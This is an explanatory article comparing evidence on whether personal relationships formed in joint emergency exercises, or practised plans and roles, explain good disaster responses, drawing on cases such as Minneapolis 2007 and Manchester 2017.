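# Relationships formed in emergency exercises and their use in real emergencies

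## What exercises are and how researchers study relationships between responders

An emergency exercise is a planned simulation in which the people who would respond to a disaster practise or discuss their response. Police forces, fire services, hospitals, utilities and government departments often hold exercises jointly, since a large emergency will force them to cooperate and their everyday work mostly does not. When agencies that trained together later respond well, it may be because their people knew each other or because they had practised what to do. The answer affects how an agency should spend its exercise budget. If knowing each other is the main benefit, who attends matters more than the scenario, and time spent socializing might help as much as the simulation. Whether participants remember each other afterwards would matter little if the benefit comes from practice.

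The response to the Boston Marathon bombing of 15 April 2013 shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of relationships. The attack killed three people and left more than 260 needing hospital care, yet every patient whom crews took from the scene that day survived. The Boston Public Health Commission, in *2013 Boston Marathon ESF-8 Health & Medical Operations*, attributed their survival to years of coordinated planning by many agencies. In its review, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) stressed prior relationships with local, state and foreign partners. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *After Action Report for the Response to the 2013 Boston Marathon Bombings* (2014), as relayed by the ambulance-trade site EMS1, described trust and rapport among key leaders. *Why Was Boston Strong?* (Leonard, Cole and colleagues, 2014) credited institutional and personal relationships, formal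 coordination practices, joint drills, and experience from real events. Boston had all of these at once, so this case alone cannot show how much each contributed. Leonard and colleagues also relied mainly on interviews with senior commanders, who had more relationships than most and may have been readier to credit them.

Lower-ranking officers coordinated less well. During the manhunt in Watertown at the end of that week, officers from many agencies arrived individually and formed teams on the spot, often with nobody clearly in command, which endangered both officers and bystanders. Those officers were mostly strangers to each other, but they also had not rehearsed anything of the kind, so this case does not separate the effects of relationships and rehearsal either.

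There are three main views on how much relationships formed in exercises matter in real emergencies. The relationships view is that planning and exercises help mainly because people get to know each other, and a responder who knows whom to call, and trusts the person who answers, gets help sooner. The plans-and-roles view is that exercises help because people learn a plan and practise their part in it, so a stranger who had learned the same part would do about as well as an acquaintance. The emergent-network view is that responders build most of their working contacts during the emergency itself, because each emergency creates different needs and involves different organisations.

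### Why strangers have to work together

A house fire involves a few crews who probably meet every month. Disasters are different in kind, as the disaster researcher E. L. Quarantelli argued in *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) after Hurricane Katrina. His example is a large plant fire in Canada that was confined to one community but drew 348 organisations, including 31 fire departments, 27 federal and 25 provincial bodies, 41 churches, hospitals and schools, and at least 52 private-sector participants. Those organisations form 60,378 possible pairs, too many for any exercise programme to introduce. In a disaster, organisations also lose some independence, because they may have to take orders from bodies that do not exist in normal times.

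Quarantelli reserves the word "catastrophe" for a worse event that destroys most of a community and disables its emergency services. Local officials may be dead, injured or out of contact, so outsiders have to take over their leadership roles, and the relationships those officials had built are then of little use.

### Kinds of exercise, and who meets whom

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) distinguishes seven kinds of exercise in its *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020). Four consist of discussion (seminars, workshops, tabletop exercises and games), and three involve a response in real time (drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises). The doctrine remains in use, and FEMA asked for public comment on the programme's documentation in the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

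In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator presents a scenario and the participants talk through what they would do, without deploying anything. Tabletops typically last four to eight hours, according to Yale New Haven Health's *Exercise Types*. Because participants spend the whole time talking, a tabletop probably offers more conversation between agencies per hour than any other kind of exercise. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) studied healthcare staff who responded to the Manchester Arena bombing. Their paper, *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response*, cites earlier work that found discussion and networking to be the most valuable part of a tabletop.

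In a command-post exercise, which FEMA calls a functional exercise, commanders work from their emergency centres and respond to simulated events in real time, usually without moving any crews or vehicles. The contact is between managers at different centres. Of the seven kinds of exercise, this is the only one for which FEMA lists stronger cooperative relationships as an outcome.

A full-scale exercise adds the crews and the vehicles. Several agencies act out the response with real staff and equipment, so front-line workers also get to deal with their counterparts. These exercises are expensive and correspondingly rare. According to Skryabina and colleagues, English hospitals must hold a tabletop every year but a major live exercise and a command-post exercise only every three years. (A drill, by contrast, usually tests one operation within one agency and introduces nobody to anybody.)

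A bigger exercise may not create more relationships. In *Application of Social Network Analysis Methods to Quantitatively Assess Exercise Coordination*, Su (2011) used evaluators' logs from the Portland site of Top Officials 4 to code who had communicated with whom. Top Officials 4 was a US exercise held in October 2007, with more than 15,000 participants across all its sites. Su identified 165 distinct players in the logs, mostly agencies or teams. Of the 13,530 possible pairs, only 741 (5.5%) had any recorded communication, and about three-quarters of those averaged less than one exchange in five hours. Evaluators wrote down what they happened to hear and thought important, so the true figure is probably higher. But even if they missed three pairs for every one they recorded, most pairs never communicated.

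The meetings before an exercise may matter more for relationships than the exercise itself. FEMA describes five kinds of planning meeting, from a session on the concept and objectives to a final review, and expects much of the work to happen between them. According to FEMA's *Continuum of Exercises*, seminars demand the least commitment and full-scale exercises the most. For an exercise with many agencies, the planning team includes someone from each relevant discipline. These planners typically do not play in the exercise because they know what will happen. So an agency's planner may meet her counterparts five times and exchange drafts with them in between, while the colleague who plays meets them once. A researcher who surveys only the players will miss the relationships that had the longest time to form. How useful those relationships are in a real emergency depends on whether the planner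 has a job in the response.

### What an exercise can leave behind

After a fire service and a hospital hold an exercise about a chemical spill, the fire chief may know the hospital's emergency coordinator well enough to ring her at night. The two organisations may have signed an agreement about who decontaminates casualties. Staff on both sides may have learned what the plan requires of them, and the crews may have become faster at putting up the decontamination tent. An exercise can thus produce acquaintance between people, agreement between organisations, knowledge of the plan, and practised skill, and it can produce any of these without the others. They are also lost in different ways. If the fire chief retires, the fire service loses his acquaintance with the coordinator but keeps the agreement. If the crews do not practise for three years, they will be slow with the tent even if everyone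 is on good terms.

What an exercise produces depends to some extent on its type. FEMA associates workshops with mutual aid agreements (promises between jurisdictions to lend each other crews and equipment), tabletops with a better understanding of roles, and drills with skills. In practice, one exercise can produce several of these results. Jackson and McKay (2011), in *Preparedness Exercises 2.0*, list planning, coordination between agencies, public education, training and evaluation as the usual goals, and note that organisers sometimes want one exercise to serve all of them because exercises cost so much. This makes relationships harder to study, because agencies in a joint exercise usually get to know each other and practise their skills on the same day, and either could explain why they later do well.

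Skryabina and colleagues use the Kirkpatrick model from education, which sorts the effects of training into four levels: whether participants liked it, what they learned, whether they behaved differently afterwards, and whether results improved. When participants rate networking as the best part of a tabletop exercise, they provide evidence only at the first level. Showing that relationships help requires evidence that people used them during an emergency and that this improved the response.

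### Personal ties and organisational ties

Network researchers use the word "tie" for a working relationship between people or organisations. The fire chief's acquaintance with the hospital coordinator is a personal tie, while the decontamination agreement is an organisational tie that can outlast everybody who negotiated it. The two are easy to confuse in practice because organisations communicate only through people. *Methodological considerations in pre- and post-emergency network identification and data collection* (Faas, Velez and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers handled this problem when studying wildfires in the American Northwest. They surveyed the leaders who would speak for each organisation and treated ties between leaders as a stand-in for ties between organisations, but they gave people and organisations separate identification numbers. When a county elected a new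 sheriff, the sheriff's office kept its number and the new sheriff received his own, so the researchers could tell whether a relationship had survived the change or only appeared to.

Formal systems are meant to make personal ties less necessary. The best known is the Incident Command System, a standard North American scheme of roles and reporting lines for managing an emergency. An incident commander is in charge of officers with fixed titles and duties, such as an operations section chief, a public information officer, and a liaison officer who deals with the cooperating agencies day to day. A responder from three counties away can ask for the liaison officer without knowing who that is. When several agencies share authority, their commanders can form a "unified command" and decide jointly. Congress mandated the National Incident Management System in 2002 so that organisations meeting for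 the first time in an emergency would already use the same procedures. Leonard and colleagues think such common systems can save lives when responders have never met, though they judged the national system's adoption incomplete, especially at street level. Quarantelli, by contrast, called an incident command system "a dubious arrangement even for disasters".

### How researchers record and count ties

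To study the network of responders in an emergency, researchers need to know who knew whom beforehand and who worked with whom during the event. They can get this information from documents, such as mutual aid agreements and official situation reports, or from evaluators' logs, as Su did. Documents are convenient, but Faas and colleagues warn that response plans can be poor indicators of the networks that actually form. Researchers can also ask people directly. Before the fire season, Faas and colleagues sent each respondent a list of names and asked which people the respondent knew personally, meaning that they had interacted on several occasions, and which would go out of their way to help in a wildfire. After a fire, they asked how often the respondent had dealt with each person on a new list and how much room for improvement there had been.

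Some studies do the same for whole organisations. *Filling the gap between disaster preparedness and response networks* reports a survey of 94 organisations before and after the Seoul floods of 2013. These studies usually compare a preparedness network (the ties through which organisations plan, train and exercise together) with a response network (the ties through which they work together during the emergency).

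A small invented case shows how the counting goes. Five people respond to a flood: Ana, the fire chief; Ben, the sheriff; Chloe, who coordinates emergencies at the hospital; Dev, who runs a charity's shelters; and Ellen, from the power company. Five people make ten pairs. Before the flood, four pairs knew each other: Ana and Ben, Ana and Chloe, Ben and Chloe, Dev and Ellen. During the flood, five pairs worked together: Ana and Ben, Ben and Chloe, Ana and Dev, Chloe and Dev, Ben and Ellen. Comparing the two lists gives this count:

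| | Worked together in the flood | Did not work together |
|---|---|---|
| Knew each other before | 2 (activated ties) | 2 (unused ties) |
| Did not know each other before | 3 (new ties) | 3 (no tie at any point) |

An activated tie is a pre-existing tie that people used during the emergency. In this flood, people activated two of the four pre-existing ties, and three of the six pairs who had been strangers also worked together. Both rates are half, so knowing somebody made no difference to whom people worked with. The activation rate alone could be taken as support for the relationships view, and the fact that three of the five working ties were new could be taken as support for the emergent-network view. Both figures are correct, but neither is very informative alone because neither compares pairs who knew each other with pairs who didn't.

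The comparison with strangers matters even more in a large response. A group of 100 responders contains 4,950 pairs. If 200 of those pairs already know each other, and half of them work together compared with only 5% of the strangers, the response will contain 100 ties between acquaintances and nearly 240 new ones. About 70% of the ties are then new, even though acquaintances were ten times as likely to work together. A high share of new ties is therefore weak evidence that existing relationships don't matter, unless the researcher also counts the strangers who could have worked together but did not.

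These counts also don't show where a pre-existing tie came from. Ana and Ben may have met in an exercise, at road accidents over twenty years, or at school. Friendship can also come before the exercise. A study in the Intersector Project's collection, which treated friendship, preparedness and response as separate networks, suggests that friendships encourage organisations to take part in joint preparedness. To credit an exercise with a tie, a researcher has to ask about the tie both before and after the exercise.

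Getting people to answer is also difficult. Because nobody knows in advance where a fire will start, Faas and colleagues surveyed responders across 109 counties and 137 Forest Service districts. The fires they later studied involved 54 of those counties and 34 of the districts. They waited until a fire was about half contained before telephoning its commanders, because an earlier call might have interfered with the firefighting and the team might have left before a later one. Of the people on the post-fire lists, 46% replied. Even random nonresponse at that rate would leave roughly three in ten pairs with no reply from either person, and the survey can't record a tie between two people who didn't reply. The actual response was uneven, with 95% of members of incident management teams, the specialists who arrive to run a large fire, replying, while the figure for local organisations was 37%.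 The data are therefore least complete for the sheriffs, fire departments and county officials who work in the area before and after the fire.

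## The case that personal relationships carry the benefit

On 19 July 1989, a United Airlines DC-10 with 296 people on board crashed while attempting an emergency landing at Sioux City, Iowa. The National Transportation Safety Board counted 111 deaths. FEMA's training materials still praised the rescue fifteen years later. Gary Brown, the emergency services director of the surrounding county, gave more credit to the relationships among the people involved than to their written plan. *The Plan*, a National History Day student project, quotes him as saying, "What really made a difference was that group of people knowing each other." He added that the plan gave them a basis, and that they had got to know each other by working on it.

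Many emergency managers hold some version of this view. *Disaster Exercises Avoiding a Train Wreck* (2004), a trade article for ambulance crews from HMP Global Learning Network, is one of the strongest statements of it. It argues that the meetings, discussions and negotiations before an exercise do more to limit the damage of a disaster than any other part of the process, because people form personal relationships there. The writer had watched a full-scale exercise in Buenos Aires in June 2000, in which the organisers drove a train engine into a school bus. He could find no command system, and nobody could tell him who was in charge. But nearly all of the dozens of responders greeted each other by name, and they got the mock victims to suitable hospitals quickly.

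This story is weak evidence for the value of exercises. The patients were actors, and many of the responders had worked together after the 1994 bombing of a Jewish community centre in the city, so much of their familiarity came from a real disaster.

### Planning as a way of meeting people

Quarantelli and his fellow disaster sociologist Russell Dynes argued earlier that planning matters more as a process than as a document. To write a joint plan, a hospital has to tell the fire service how many casualties it can take, and the fire service has to admit that it can't decontaminate them all first. They argue and reach an agreement. The document records the agreement, but the people in the room also know who was reluctant, who actually makes the decisions, and which promises are optimistic. A county that copies its neighbour's plan doesn't gain this knowledge.

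According to *Perspectives of Community- and Faith-Based Organizations about Partnering with Local Health Departments* (Stajura, Glik and colleagues, 2012), the public administration scholar Kapucu argues that places repeatedly threatened by hurricanes have to plan repeatedly, and that this improves relationships between local government and community groups in much the same way as exercises would.

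California's government has deliberately used planning in this way. The state already had its own emergency management system when the federal government required every state to adopt the national one. *Preparing for Disasters* (O'Brien, Callahan and colleagues, 2008) describes how a facilitator hired in 2006 brought the agencies together to reconcile the two. He put them on an equal footing whatever their political standing, had them edit the drafts jointly, and kept any single agency from directing the work. The agencies then took the result to the governor together. The work produced a compliance document, but its listed tasks also included building trust. The state's Golden Guardian exercise that year also had a long run-up of concept meetings, seminars, workshops, tabletops and functional exercises before anyone deployed a vehicle.

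The same publication contains a study of relief organisations after the 2004 Asian tsunami and Hurricane Katrina. It concludes that coordination requires common procedures, but that organisations also need to be able to create trust quickly and to have taken part in other networks before. The conclusion comes from interviews with aid workers and a literature review, so it shows what experienced people think helped, but the study did not measure how much it helped.

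### What an acquaintance can do that a stranger can't

The most obvious advantage is knowing whom to call. When a motorway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, the governor and the mayor both had to address the public, and separate statements could have contradicted each other. According to the U.S. Fire Administration's *I-35W Bridge Collapse and Response* (2007), state emergency managers knew their counterparts in the city's office and arranged a joint release with one phone call.

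A good directory might have worked as well as personal relationships, although directories go out of date. In 1994 a mobile phone company in Oklahoma City helped set up a disaster council of senior managers from local agencies, hospitals and the media, which compiled a list of key members' mobile numbers. After the bombing of the city's federal building on 19 April 1995, calls overwhelmed the network, and the company gave the listed numbers priority. The list helped whether or not the people on it liked or remembered each other, and the Oklahoma Department of Civil Emergency Management's *After Action Report* recommends extending the scheme to other communities. In Minneapolis, however, the emergency call centre failed to summon everyone it should have, partly because nobody had updated its call lists. Someone who speaks to a colleague every month will usually know if she has changed jobs.

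Trust can also save the time it takes to check a report, which is part of what emergency managers in Alberta mean by the "speed of trust". A responder who has worked with the caller knows whether the caller tends to exaggerate. Reports that nobody can assess can disrupt a response, as they did after the Oklahoma City bombing. Soon after the explosion, people ran north from the building saying that someone had found another bomb. The incident commander could neither confirm nor rule this out, so he moved his command post two blocks. At least two such scares forced rescuers out of a building where people were trapped. Presumably the commander could have judged a warning more easily if it had come from a bomb-squad officer he knew, though this is a guess. Trust can also do harm, because a false report from a trusted colleague will travel further before anyone checks it.

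Personal relationships can also help an agency get aid before a formal agreement exists. A fire chief who lends a crew without an agreement risks not being paid and leaves his own town with less cover. He is more likely to take that risk for someone he expects to return the favour. California's mutual aid system, which now moves thousands of firefighters around the state every year, began with informal arrangements of this kind. The agencies later turned them into formal agreements with rules on reimbursement.

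Evidence from the two cities supports a more modest version of this claim. The U.S. Fire Administration wrote that trust in Minneapolis helped people to "move quickly through channels and procedures", so they were still using the channels. When the county medical examiner asked her counterpart downstream to assume that any body in the river came from the bridge, the two offices already had a mutual aid agreement. In Oklahoma City, strangers provided a great deal of help with no paperwork, but much of it was not what the rescuers needed. Lorries and pick-ups queued near the command post with everything from wheelbarrows to football helmets, and the Oklahoma Department of Civil Emergency Management considered the handling of donations one of the main deficiencies in state and local planning. Acquaintances are more useful for getting the right help, because rescuers can ask them for something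 specific.

Working well with another agency depends on knowing what it can and can't do. Stajura and colleagues interviewed representatives of 20 American community and religious groups about their dealings with local health departments. When expectations caused trouble between partners, it was nearly always because one had overestimated what the other could do and then felt let down. The groups also complained that health departments overlooked help the groups could have given. For *Organizational Changes Needed in Disasters and Public Health Emergencies*, Wennman, Jacobson and colleagues (2022) interviewed a senior manager at a large Swedish hospital during the COVID-19 pandemic. The manager said that exercises with other organisations teach people each other's limits and capabilities and make later contact easier.

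In Oklahoma City, some officials did not know that state or federal emergency plans existed. They called agencies directly for help, which slowed the agencies down because they then had to go back and do the coordination that the law required. This kind of knowledge may be the most plausible benefit of meeting before a disaster. It is also the hardest benefit to attribute to personal relationships, since a person can learn what the state's plan allows by reading it.

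The last way relationships help is by making disagreement quicker. Strangers may hide an objection out of politeness or turn it into a contest over status, whereas people who have argued before can say "that won't work" and move on. The HMP Global Learning Network article describes an exercise in an emergency operations centre, the room from which officials support the responders at the scene. The exercise stalled because people from nearly two dozen agencies were arguing over how to fill in forms. One participant suggested that they try to meet one request from the field quickly, and the group did so. It's easier to suggest this to people you know, but the article doesn't say how well the participants knew each other, and a clear goal may have been all they needed.

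In Minneapolis, the U.S. Fire Administration found no turf battles and attributed this to relationships built over years. But the fire service put its command post on a neighbouring bridge, the police chose a different place, and the two posts did not merge until the rescues were over. The two services stayed in close radio contact, but ambulance managers had no single point of contact. Good relationships may have prevented a quarrel over the location without leading to a joint decision. People who want to stay on good terms can also avoid a necessary disagreement.

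### Why this should matter most when the plan fails

Suppose under a flood plan, the hospital is supposed to call the county for boats, but the county's boats are on the wrong side of a washed-out road and the plan lists no alternative. A coordinator who has only the plan can report the problem to a superior and wait. A coordinator who spent a day at an exercise next to someone from the power company may remember that his crews have boats, and may also know that he would send them. The plan lists the contacts its writers thought people would need, but a coordinator's acquaintances include many others. The further an emergency departs from what the planners expected, the more often the useful contact will be missing from the plan. On this argument, relationships should make little difference in a routine fire but a large difference in an unfamiliar emergency.

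This argument has at least two difficulties. First, a plan can be general enough to cover surprises. Sioux City's plan, Brown said, "didn't specifically say" what to do in a plane crash, because it covered any event with mass casualties. Second, personal channels can undermine a plan that would have worked. Under the Minneapolis area's plan for incidents with many casualties, ambulance crews were supposed to go through a coordination centre, which would track the patients and spread them among hospitals. Many crews instead rang the hospitals directly on their mobile phones, as they would on an ordinary day. The centre tracked only 20% of the patients, despite repeated instructions from dispatchers. The U.S. Fire Administration blamed everyday habit, and the crews may not have known the people who answered. But on the relationships view, people should call whoever they usually call, and here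 that left nobody with an overall picture. All but one of the patients taken to hospital survived, so the lapse seems to have done little harm.

### Minneapolis, 2002 to 2007

Of the American cities that supporters of this view cite, Minneapolis has the clearest official account linking an earlier exercise to a later response. Eighty senior officials from the city, Hennepin County and the state spent four days at a FEMA course at Mount Weather, Virginia, in March 2002. Elected politicians and staff attended together. The group tested the city's emergency plan against several scenarios and looked for weaknesses.

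Shortly after 6 p.m. on 1 August 2007, the Interstate 35W bridge fell into the Mississippi with about 120 vehicles on it. The collapse killed 13 people and injured 121. The county sheriff had jurisdiction over the river and the city over its banks, while the state operated the bridge, so no agency could have managed alone. The city opened its emergency operations centre at 6:20. Command at the scene passed smoothly from the fire service to the police, and later from the city to the state. When the U.S. Fire Administration's investigators asked key people in the main agencies what explained their success, they all answered "relationships". One leader who had been in the operations centre said it was hard to overstate how important the Mount Weather course had been. Responders also told Government Technology, a trade magazine, that they owed their success to human ties.

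The effect of the relationships is hard to separate from the other changes the course brought about in the city. Afterwards, officials set up working groups to deal with the weaknesses they had found. Minneapolis put $20 million towards new radios that let agencies talk to each other, $5.2 million into a dispatch system that could locate emergency vehicles, and $8 million into three specialist teams, one of them for collapsed structures. More than half of the city's 4,000 employees received training in the national incident management system. Responders said the radios "saved our lives". The senior commanders had also dealt with smaller real incidents together, so they might have known each other well without going to Virginia.

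Jim Clack, a former Minneapolis fire chief who had since moved to Baltimore's fire department, told Government Technology that the group fumbled through the first exercise of the four-day course, did better in the second, and was "pretty good" by the third. The group may have improved because its members got to know each other, but practice could also explain it. In the real emergency, crews cleared the collapse zone of victims within 95 minutes of the first emergency call. *Emergency Medical Services Response to a Major Freeway Bridge Collapse* (2013), an account of the ambulance response, attributes this success to something other than personal relationships, and describes a common regional plan that the services had exercised as critical.

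The official report comes from the U.S. Fire Administration, which is part of FEMA, the agency that ran the course, and which lets local authorities review its drafts. Nearly all of the 34 listed interviewees worked for the agencies whose performance the investigators were reviewing. This doesn't mean the report is wrong, and it openly describes what went badly. But nobody involved had much reason to ask whether the city would have done as well with the radios but without the friendships.

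### Two cities where the link is weaker

In early 1994 Oklahoma City's leaders spent a week at the federal training centre in Emmitsburg, Maryland, where they attended classes, did team building and took part in a simulated emergency. Nextgov's *An immersion excursion* (2003) reports that city officials called this training critical to their response to the 1995 bombing, which killed 168 people.

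The claim that the Emmitsburg week helped comes from people who attended it, and the state's own review does not support it. The Oklahoma Department of Civil Emergency Management lists eight major reasons why the operation ran smoothly, including the city's plentiful emergency resources, the small search area, strong leadership, and "unparalleled" cooperation between levels of government. It does not list the course or earlier acquaintance. The department also criticised the city's coordination, because the post of emergency management director had been vacant for about ten months and the city had turned its emergency operations centre into a call centre years before. It recommended that "relationships must be established", which suggests it did not think existing relationships had made the difference. However, the state and the city disagreed about how to organise emergency management, so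 the department may have been slow to give the city credit.

There is good evidence that Sioux City had prepared. The Los Angeles Times' *Sioux City Had Its Emergency Rescue Teams at Ready* reported that the area's services had practised for almost the same problem in 1987 and had drilled again two weeks before the crash. A year later the newspaper quoted a Californian fire captain who noted that Sioux City's officials met every month to plan, while agencies in his own county held a drill about once a year. But among these sources, only Brown emphasises acquaintance. The county's incident report, as National History Day relays it, concludes by crediting planning. Hildreth's *Disaster Planning Pays Off at Sioux City Air Crash* (1989) credits the annual drills and a careful plan for traffic and security, which helped rescuers get about 40 critically injured people to hospital within 45 minutes.

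People can have practised for a disaster without knowing their local colleagues. Ralph Reeder, one of only two neurosurgeons in Sioux City, was on duty there two weeks after moving to the city. He told Midwest Medical Edition's *What we learned from… Flight 232* that he knew perhaps seven physicians in town and barely knew where the bathrooms were. But he had been through several mass-casualty simulations as a trainee in another state. One surgeon's experience can't show which kind of preparation matters more, but researchers could compare the two if they found enough people like him and enough long-standing locals who had never practised.

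### Neighbouring countries and the 2009 pandemic

Relationships ought to be especially valuable between countries, because no common superior can order two health ministries to cooperate. Between August 2006 and December 2008, health officials and researchers from RAND, an American research institute, ran a dozen tabletop exercises on pandemic influenza with 558 participants from 14 countries. Dausey and Moore (2014), in *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness in Asia, the Middle East*, describe them. Three crossed borders:

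| Region | Date | Participants | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asia | March 2007 | 59 | 16.5 hours |
| Middle East | August 2008 | 32 | 15 hours |
| East Africa | December 2008 | 35 | 12 hours |

The countries already belonged to regional disease surveillance networks, through which neighbours share information about outbreaks. One network joined Israel, Jordan and Palestine. In the exercises, officials talked through an unfolding pandemic topic by topic and had to make concrete decisions before moving on. They often named relationships across sectors and borders as one of the most useful results, along with greater awareness of the threat and better-tested plans.

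The influenza pandemic of 2009 began a few months after the East African exercise. According to Dausey and Moore, countries that had exercised together reported that this improved their response. This is about as close to a natural experiment as the subject offers, because a real pandemic followed exercises on the same threat while many of the participants were probably still in their jobs. But it can't show that relationships caused the improvement. The officials had rehearsed a pandemic and then faced one, so practice explains the result at least as well. The networks also existed before the exercises, and their members may have been in contact for years. Dausey and Moore helped to design and run the exercises, and they don't compare these countries with neighbours that had no joint exercise.

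In the Middle Eastern exercise, 91% of participants said they understood the different organisations' roles better afterwards, though only 59% rated the overall quality good or excellent. In the five other exercises that used the same question about quality, 86% or more gave those ratings. Officials from governments in conflict may learn a good deal from two days together even if they don't enjoy them.

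### How much weight the testimony can bear

A manager who settled a joint statement with one phone call knows whether she had already met the person she called, and can probably estimate fairly well how long it would have taken to find the right person otherwise. She is much less able to judge whether relationships, rather than radios or training, made the whole response succeed. She saw only part of the response, and she could not see how it would have gone if the agencies' staff had not known each other.

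The way people collect these accounts makes this worse. Suppose joint exercises are so common that senior responders know each other in nine cities out of ten, but that this has no effect on how well they respond. Responders will then have known each other in nine out of ten successes and the same share of failures. An interviewer who visits only the successes will hear about relationships almost everywhere, and won't discover that they were just as common where the response failed.

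People seldom record such failures. After a bad response, investigators look for a missing procedure or a broken radio, and few managers volunteer that they had trained with everyone involved and it hadn't helped. The Minneapolis report contains some small examples because its investigators recorded problems as well as successes. When the fire commander ordered everyone off the unstable bridge, many police officers and ambulance staff stayed. The investigators recommended better knowledge of evacuation signals. They credited relationships with the cooperation that worked, but did not consider whether relationships had failed here, or whether those who stayed had ever met the commander.

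## The case that practised plans and roles carry the benefit

The police officers and ambulance staff who stayed on the unstable bridge in Minneapolis could have obeyed the fire commander without knowing anyone in the fire service, as long as they recognised the signal to leave. On the plans-and-roles view, most of what people need to learn from an exercise is similar: the radio channels, the forms and who decides what.

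The main argument for this view is that one person can know only a small share of the people who respond to a large disaster. Suppose an emergency manager keeps up with as many as 50 people in other agencies. She might know half of the 100 outsiders brought in for a flood, but at most 1% of the 5,000 brought in for a hurricane. She has few extra roles to learn for the hurricane, though, since each agency still has someone in charge and someone who deals with other agencies. Her acquaintances also go off shift, and their replacements have the same duties but may not know her.

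### How strangers can take charge

The management of American wildfires shows how far roles can replace acquaintance. Nowell, Steelman and colleagues (2018), in *The Structure of Effective Governance of Disaster Response Networks*, drew on the views of 25 of the country's most experienced incident commanders, who lead visiting teams of specialists. At the time of the research, the country had fewer than 20 teams with the top qualification. According to Nowell and colleagues, the Forest Service can hire such a team when a fire in a National Forest outgrows the local crews. The agency signs a document delegating its authority over the fire to the visiting commander, who then controls every crew assigned to the team without having to consult the fire departments that lent them. This authority ends at the edge of the forest, so if the fire crosses onto county land, the commander needs the county's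 signature too.

The officials who sign, such as forest supervisors, have some assurance about the commander they are putting in charge, even if they have never met. Incidents and responders are rated on the same five-level scale, and the most qualified teams go to the most dangerous fires. Responders move up the scale through experience, training and demonstrated skill, and typically take 25 to 30 years to become a commander at the top level.

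In 1996 the organisation theorists Debra Meyerson, Karl Weick and Roderick Kramer used the term "swift trust" for the trust found in temporary groups, such as film crews, whose members have to depend on each other at once and have no time to build trust gradually. They argued that members bring this trust with them. Each treats the others mainly as holders of roles, expects a camera operator to do what camera operators usually do, and revises that assumption if someone lets them down. In the same way, a paramedic can take a firefighter's word that a floor will hold, because she knows roughly what firefighters learn. This only works while the roles are clear. If the firefighter starts treating patients, what the paramedic expects of firefighters is no longer much help to her.

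Swift trust differs from the "speed of trust" that emergency managers in Alberta value, which comes from having worked with a particular person. An exercise could strengthen swift trust by teaching a hospital manager what fire commanders do. If that is the main benefit, exercising with fire commanders from another region should help her nearly as much as exercising with local ones, and researchers could test this. The theory explains how strangers can cooperate, but it doesn't show that they cooperate as well as acquaintances.

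Assigning roles on paper is not enough either. Nowell and colleagues point out that most people who respond to major disasters rarely experience one, so they may never have carried out their formal roles before. Defenders of the plans-and-roles view therefore want people to practise their roles, as Manchester's hospitals happened to do shortly before they needed to perform them.

### Manchester's hospitals, 2017

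In early 2017 the health services of Greater Manchester were developing a plan that set how many patients, and of what kinds, each hospital would take after a large attack. Skryabina and colleagues describe two exercises that tested it. At a tabletop exercise called Elsa on 22 March, 108 people, mainly commanders from the region's health organisations, talked through a scenario with about 400 casualties. A week later, Exercise Socrates simulated a bombing and shooting at Manchester airport in real time. Ambulance staff sent 187 simulated casualties to hospitals according to the plan, and hospital teams practised receiving them.

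On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the end of a concert at Manchester Arena. The ambulance service used the plan for distributing casualties among hospitals, although it was still a draft. One hospital interviewee thought nobody would have decided to use it without the results of Exercise Socrates.

With this plan, the ambulance controllers didn't have to ring round for beds, so they didn't need to know whom to call. "The hospitals just knew they were going to take ten patients," another interviewee said. The Minneapolis coordination centre had wanted to achieve roughly the same thing ten years earlier.

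Skryabina and colleagues surveyed health staff between August and December 2017. They asked health organisations to pass on a link, and 86 people replied, 79 of whom had responded to the Manchester bombing. Of the 86, 36 had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not. (Three of the 36 were London responders who had attended a different exercise.) The two groups answered as follows:

| | Had exercised | Had not exercised |
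|---|---|---|
| Rating of own training | 3.61 | 3.06 |
| Rating of own performance | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| Rating of organisation's command and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| Rating of organisation's external communication | 3.42 | 3.64 |
| Said their main role was clear | 92% | 90% |
| Said they followed the plan | 79% | 79% |

Of 18 comparisons of how effective people thought the response had been, only the difference in training was statistically significant (p = 0.001). It would remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The size of the difference is harder to interpret, because the paper describes a four-point scale but several of the averages are above four.

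Staff who had taken part in exercises felt better trained than colleagues who hadn't, but they didn't think they had performed better. Perhaps the exercises made no difference to performance, or perhaps they also helped the colleagues who had missed them. A comparison between individuals can't detect a benefit that they all shared. One consultant recalled that others were glad to have people there who knew what they were doing. The distribution plan also helped every hospital that received patients under it, whoever was on duty.

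Of the 28 people who had attended Socrates, 24 (86%) said an exercise had made a difference to their ability to respond, compared with 5 of the 13 (38%) who had attended Elsa. Of the eight people who had attended both, five credited Socrates and three credited Elsa. If exercises help mainly because people get to know each other, Elsa should have done better, since it was a tabletop exercise consisting of conversation between people from different organisations. But the Elsa group was very small, and 70% of all respondents had hands-on roles on the night, so Socrates, which involved handling patients, was closer to the work they had to do.

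The researchers then interviewed 21 of the Manchester responders, 13 of whom had exercised. The most common theme was the chance to practise the response, which came up in 11 interviews. Knowing what to do came up in ten and having a plan in eight. One person described panicking for a couple of minutes until they found their action card, a short list of instructions for their role. They then set up the control room more or less automatically. In seven interviews, people described changing normal procedure on the night because of something they had learned in an exercise. One hospital kept injured parents and children together instead of sending them to separate departments. One interviewee kept operating theatres free for head injuries and was sure the decision came from the exercise. In four interviews, people mentioned faults that the exercises had exposed and staff had corrected before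 May, including problems with the blood supply.

Relationships did not emerge as a separate theme, although a few people mentioned them. One said that many staff in so large a hospital never meet, and that the Socrates exercise had helped them to appreciate each other's roles. Another, who arrived on the night and saw colleagues from the exercise, said "we looked at each other and went, okay, we've done this." That remark could support either view, because the colleagues recognised each other but seem to have been reassured by the fact that they had all practised.

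The study is a weak test of whether ties between organisations matter. Of the 86 respondents, 64 worked in acute hospital trusts and only five in an ambulance service, so most were describing cooperation within a hospital. The survey's questions were mainly about training, equipment, roles and performance, and also about the plan. None covered how well respondents knew their counterparts in other organisations, and people asked about their training will naturally talk about practice.

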